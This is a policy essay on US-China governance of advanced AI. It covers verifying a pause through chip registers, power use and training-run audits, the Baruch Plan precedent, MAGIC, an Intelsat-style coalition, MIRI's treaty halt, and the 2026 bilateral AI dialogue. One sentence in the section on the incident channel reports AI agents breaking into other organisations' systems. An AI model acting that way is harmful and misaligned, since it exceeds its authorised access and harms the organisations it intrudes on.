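An American promise to pause or to use AGI peacefully is more credible abroad if someone in the United States can check whether it is kept. In a 1994 article, Fearon argued that a leader's public threats are more believable to foreign governments because citizens may punish a leader who backs down. Public promises can work the same way. But if Americans couldn't find out that a secret project had broken its promise, they couldn't punish anyone for it, and Beijing, knowing this, would have less reason to believe the promise.

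Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that the United States has really paused. If the US government would always announce a real pause, but would also announce one 60% of the time when it hadn't paused, an announcement raises their confidence only to about 63%. If independent auditors, a free press and protected whistleblowers cut the chance of a false announcement to 10%, an announcement raises their confidence to about 91%. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, a government that cared only about survival needed to be more than 90% sure that its rival would hold back before it would do the same.

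Chessen and Martell would make the whole programme open and civilian, like Apollo. They think secret, centralised work would increase suspicion at home and could start a militarised race with China. Openness would make an American pause easier to believe, but it would also give China more to copy.

The concentration of power also makes it harder for Beijing to trust an American promise of restraint. A president may make the promise sincerely, but it would not bind a few people inside the project who could take control of it. If the president dismissed board members who objected, Chinese leaders could see him removing the people who had the power to make him stop. American leaders would find it even harder to judge a Chinese project, since China has no independent press or opposition party that could expose a broken promise.

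## Whether a single project makes agreement easier

Supporters of centralisation can reply that a single project gives Beijing one party to bargain with, even if Beijing distrusts a secret project. An agreement to slow down can fail if any developer suspects another of cheating, and twelve companies form 66 pairs of competitors, while two national projects form only one. If each developer has a 95% chance of keeping a promise to pause, the chance that all twelve keep it is 54%, compared with 90% for two.

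A national project would also let a president keep his side of an agreement. If he agreed to pause training today, he would have to rely on the White House Accord, which nobody can enforce, or ask Congress for a new law. The director of a merged project could order it to stop. Inspectors would also deal with one organisation instead of a dozen, each with its own software, contracts and lawyers.

Most of this advantage comes from the government's authority over developers and would not require merging them. Companies built America's missiles, but the US government signed the treaties with Moscow and then stopped ordering the missiles. It could control AI similarly by licensing large training runs, and the Chinese government can already give its companies orders. A president who couldn't persuade Congress to pass a licensing law might not be able to persuade it to approve a merger either.

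A government with the authority to keep an agreement can also break it secretly. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments had little proof until one of the programme's leading scientists defected in 1989. If American companies secretly broke a pause, their competitors would have a commercial reason to expose them.

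### Secrecy, prestige and the people who want to win

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had a state-run nuclear weapons programme, and they tried to agree on a complete ban on tests. American negotiators wanted seven inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, who feared spying, would accept only two or three. The treaty they signed in 1963 therefore banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but still allowed underground tests.

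Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who offer a general explanation for such failures: inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. A company that opens its records to inspectors risks losing trade secrets. A military AI project would also risk showing a rival its weapons and where to attack it. An inspector could also memorise a new training method, whereas someone who had seen a missile silo would still have to build the missile.

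Prestige would be another obstacle. A president who had promised to beat China would be embarrassed to announce a draw. The project's own staff might also lobby against an agreement, as the directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories did in 1978. President Carter was considering a complete nuclear test ban, and they warned him that American weapons would become unreliable without tests. Harold Agnew, who ran Los Alamos, later claimed that they had changed Carter's mind. The United States did not sign such a ban until 1996, and the Senate has never ratified it.

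AI companies also lobby against limits and have investors to satisfy. But a company can keep selling its existing models during a pause, while a secret project with no customers would have little to do except prepare to resume development.

### What inspectors would count

Verification is how states check that others keep an agreement. Inspectors would have to count the things developers need to build superintelligence, because they can't count superintelligence itself.

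| What to count | How | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory sales records, serial numbers, surprise visits to data centres | Smuggled chips, an undeclared chip factory, machines sold before the count began |
| Power use | Satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment, heat sensors, grid records | Small or underground sites, and the purpose of the computing |
| Training runs | Logs, saved copies of the model, repeating a sample of the work | Training disguised as customer service, or split among many sites |
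| Research | Interviews, audits, protected whistleblowers | New methods that need fewer chips |

How useful each method is depends on the size of the training run a treaty is meant to detect. Two proposals for international control suggest limits of 10^27 and 10^24 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves about 40% of that. A run at the higher limit would occupy some 320,000 H100s for 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 450 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized gas power station. An installation drawing that much power would be very hard to hide from satellites.

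The smaller run would need only about 320 chips for the same 90 days and would use as much electricity as 400 American homes, so satellites would not detect it. To enforce the lower limit, inspectors would have to know where almost every advanced chip was.

Once a chip is on a register, checking what it is used for is difficult but possible in principle. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of the model weights they were working on. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the developer would have to produce records of a permitted training run that led to those exact weights. If 1% of a site's chips were used for forbidden work, checking 300 chips at random would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. Both countries would have to trust that nobody, including the manufacturer, had tampered with the chips.

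Unregistered chips are a bigger problem. At the end of 2025 the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If China had 12% of them and inspectors missed one in twenty, the chips they missed could complete the larger run in about eight months. The United States has many more chips, so the same error rate there would leave more of them available for cheating.

China would also have reason to refuse a full count, because Washington could use the register to learn which chips had got past its export controls. According to Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics, Washington tightened those controls again three days before the two presidents met in November. It restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign factories for chips at 16 nanometres and below, and their access to Nvidia's processors.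 In a crisis, the register would also serve as a list of targets, and American officials would have the same worry about their own sites. A neutral body could hold the locations and report only violations, but both governments would have to trust it not to leak them.

### Is a superintelligence project easy to recognise?

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification than these numbers suggest. They take two conditions for successful arms control from work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an inspector can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors have to look closely. The second is low integration, which means the technology hasn't spread widely through the armed forces and the economy. If it has, close inspection exposes many unrelated secrets.

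Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests, so a treaty covering all of it probably wouldn't work. They expect superintelligence to pass both, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres, full of recognisable AI chips, and no economy can depend on superintelligence before it exists. They think a country could protect most of its secrets with fairly minor precautions, such as keeping its superintelligence training away from the computers that run military AI.

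This argument dates from December 2024 and looks weaker two years later. Developers now use the same data centres for research and for customers. The largest training run that Epoch AI has documented, for Grok 4, would take about 160,000 H100s for 90 days. That is 11% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The other 89% could serve the public in the meantime, and the building would look the same from above with or without the run.

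Katzke and Futerman say in a footnote that control would be harder if training were spread over many sites or if new methods needed much less compute. The second is already happening. If better methods keep cutting the required compute 2.5-fold a year, a treaty would have to lower its compute limit tenfold every two and a half years to keep banning the same models.

Some training has also become easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a huge number of tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Generating those attempts takes much the same computation as answering customers, and separate sites can share the work. AI agents that do research are even harder to detect, because running them looks like running any other agent. An inspector who counted only large training runs could miss a project that used most of its chips for automated researchers.

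Superintelligence is not yet integrated into the economy, but the chips, staff and companies that might produce it are. An inspector at a site that also runs services for the public could come across the private data of millions of users. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a treaty would avoid most of the economic damage if it stopped only the next generation of models and left today's in service. That answers the economic concern well, but inspectors would still have to distinguish developing new models from running existing ones.

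So the claim holds for a site that only trains frontier models, but not for most of the places where companies train them now. This strengthens the case for centralising, which Katzke and Futerman might not welcome, since they oppose a race. A merger could move frontier training to a few dedicated sites and leave companies to sell existing models elsewhere, which would make the dangerous work easier to recognise and less tied to the economy. But if those sites were secret military ones, letting inspectors in would put more secrets at risk. A civilian project open to foreign visitors would be best for both separating out frontier training and inspecting it, though China could then copy more of its work.

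In a trust dilemma, verification doesn't have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman expect inspections mainly to create some initial confidence, which would grow as both sides kept the agreement. They consider the lack of political will a bigger obstacle than the lack of verification techniques. In 2026 both were still missing, and a government might commit more readily if someone could show that inspections worked.

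### The Baruch Plan

The United States has tried once before to put a dangerous new technology under international control. In March 1946, a group of officials and scientists led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal reported that inspection alone couldn't prevent a nuclear arms race, because plants that made reactor fuel could also make material for bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Any national plant of this kind would then be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to determine its purpose.

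Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy all stocks before settling the controls.

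The American plan put inspection before disarmament, which would have left the Soviet Union open to inspection and without a bomb while the United States still had several. The Soviet plan put disarmament first, so the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check what Stalin was building. On 1 July, soon after the talks began, the United States tested another bomb at Bikini Atoll. Igor Kurchatov's team started the first Soviet reactor on 25 December. Five days later, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

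These talks met nearly all the conditions of the bargaining argument. Only two countries' positions really mattered, and each had a single atomic programme that its government could commit by its own decision. The talks still failed, because the United States wouldn't give up its advantage before it had proof of Soviet compliance, and the Soviet Union wouldn't accept inspections that kept it behind. Stalin may also have been determined to have a bomb whatever Baruch offered, in which case no better plan would have worked. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when both had thousands of warheads and both had satellites that could count launchers.

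An agreement reached before anyone had superintelligence would avoid part of this problem, since neither side would have a finished weapon to give up. But a pause would preserve the leader's advantage in models and chips, which might appeal to Washington and annoy Beijing.

### Three alternatives to rival projects

#### One laboratory for the world

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis revived the idea of an international owner by proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Member states would jointly develop the most advanced AI in one highly secure laboratory, share the benefits, and ban such work everywhere else. As under the original nuclear plan, inspectors who found a frontier training run outside the laboratory would know at once that it was illegal.

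People often call such a laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics centre near Geneva, but CERN has no monopoly on particle physics, does no military work and publishes its results. An AI laboratory on that model could give scientists from many countries a shared machine and do useful safety research, but companies and governments could keep racing outside it.

To end the race, MAGIC would need both the United States and China as members, and each would have to let the other's scientists learn its best methods. If the agreement collapsed, both would leave with the same knowledge, and whichever had more chips would be ahead. Large joint projects are also slow. The United States, China and the other members of ITER, the fusion experiment in France, signed its agreement in 2006, and research is now due to begin in 2034. A slow pace might be welcome in a laboratory meant to prevent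 a race, as long as its members didn't lose patience and restart their own national projects.

#### A coalition led by the United States

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, wants something closer to a company. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* models the project on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, in which the American partner initially held 61%. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could buy in later, and Taiwan could join as "Chinese Taipei". Members would ban training runs above 10^27 operations unless the organisation approved them and checked that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

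The United States would own 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and later investors 23%. The last 10% would go to all countries in good standing. Votes would follow ownership, so the United States alone could decide ordinary matters. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the company that builds it, would need two-thirds of the vote. If all the shares carried votes, the United States and the other founders would just reach that threshold, with 67%. China could buy every share on offer and still have too few to block a decision.

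MacAskill adds physical limits to make up for this lopsided vote. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down, and the project would split the encrypted model weights among them. He suspects the US government might refuse to let foreign leaders shut down American data centres, so he also suggests a weaker version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

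The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and first claim on the best chips, and its partners would avoid being shut out of AGI. If the United States preferred to go alone, the partners could threaten to withhold essential chipmaking equipment. Countries that neither joined nor started their own frontier project would receive a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

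To Beijing, this would look a lot like an American national project with more money and better suppliers. The original Intelsat is not a reassuring precedent, because the Soviet Union stayed out and helped found a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Forethought presents the plan as tentative work in progress. MacAskill worries about bureaucracy and concentration of power. He has also become less sure that the project is a good idea, because he now expects AI to improve itself less explosively and companies to solve more of the safety problem for ordinary commercial reasons.

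#### A halt enforced by treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants nobody to build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. In November 2025 it published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. They would register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and stop research that made superintelligence easier to build or the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI.

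The 16-chip limit is so low because of the cap on training. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so anyone trying to exceed the cap quickly would have to combine many hidden groups of chips. The limit would also bring university departments and small businesses under inspection. The ban on research goes further, since governments would have to find out what scientists were working on even when they used hardly any chips.

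The institute concedes that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. Enforcement is another difficulty. The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in 2023 that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Katzke and Futerman, who quote him, think that fear of the conflict a race would cause might be enough to enforce an agreement. That requires all the governments involved to share Katzke and Futerman's view of the danger. A leader who thought the risk small would see a halt as a chance to get ahead. Small countries with no chance of winning a race would still need a reason to open their data centres.

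| | Members | Control | Reason to join | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | As many states as possible, including both AI powers | Joint, over the only permitted laboratory | A share of the benefits and no race | Rivals have to share their best methods |
| Intelsat-style coalition | The United States and eight allies, with others as investors | 52% of the vote for Washington | Profits, chips and some say over AGI | China gains little power by joining |
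| Treaty halt | Led by the United States and China, open to all | No shared laboratory; members monitor chips and research | Nobody loses control of superintelligence or falls under a rival's | Very intrusive inspection and little political support |

The coalition requires the least of the United States, but it would do the least to reassure China. Of the three options, only the halt addresses the race between the two countries without requiring them to build the technology together, which is also why it needs the strictest inspections.

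### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but the talks are far less ambitious than any of these plans would require. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September to discuss trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue and said it was part of the regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so finance and trade officials have led the dialogue so far.

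Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the two official texts, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Both announce a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in or by November.

Such a channel could be useful after a year in which American AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. If one of these agents accidentally got into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick way to say that it wasn't an attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out that the texts don't specify what counts as an incident or who would answer the call. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*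 that the November talks should settle which events to report, how fast, what information to share and what happens to a government that stays silent. It also wanted a common scale for grading risks. Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

The presidents met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted closer coordination on AI risks, and that both sides would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Sinocism found little else new in the Chinese account. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included that promise.

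That goes beyond the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Verification would be especially hard because an outsider can't see whether an officer studied a machine's advice or just pressed a button.

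The governments set the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether that session defined an incident or put the channel into operation. None of the commitments announced in September or at Shenzhen limits chips, training runs or the creation of a national project. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Before the summit, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

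Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, a tariff dispute could interrupt it. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and China has suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other chip-making materials to the United States only until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
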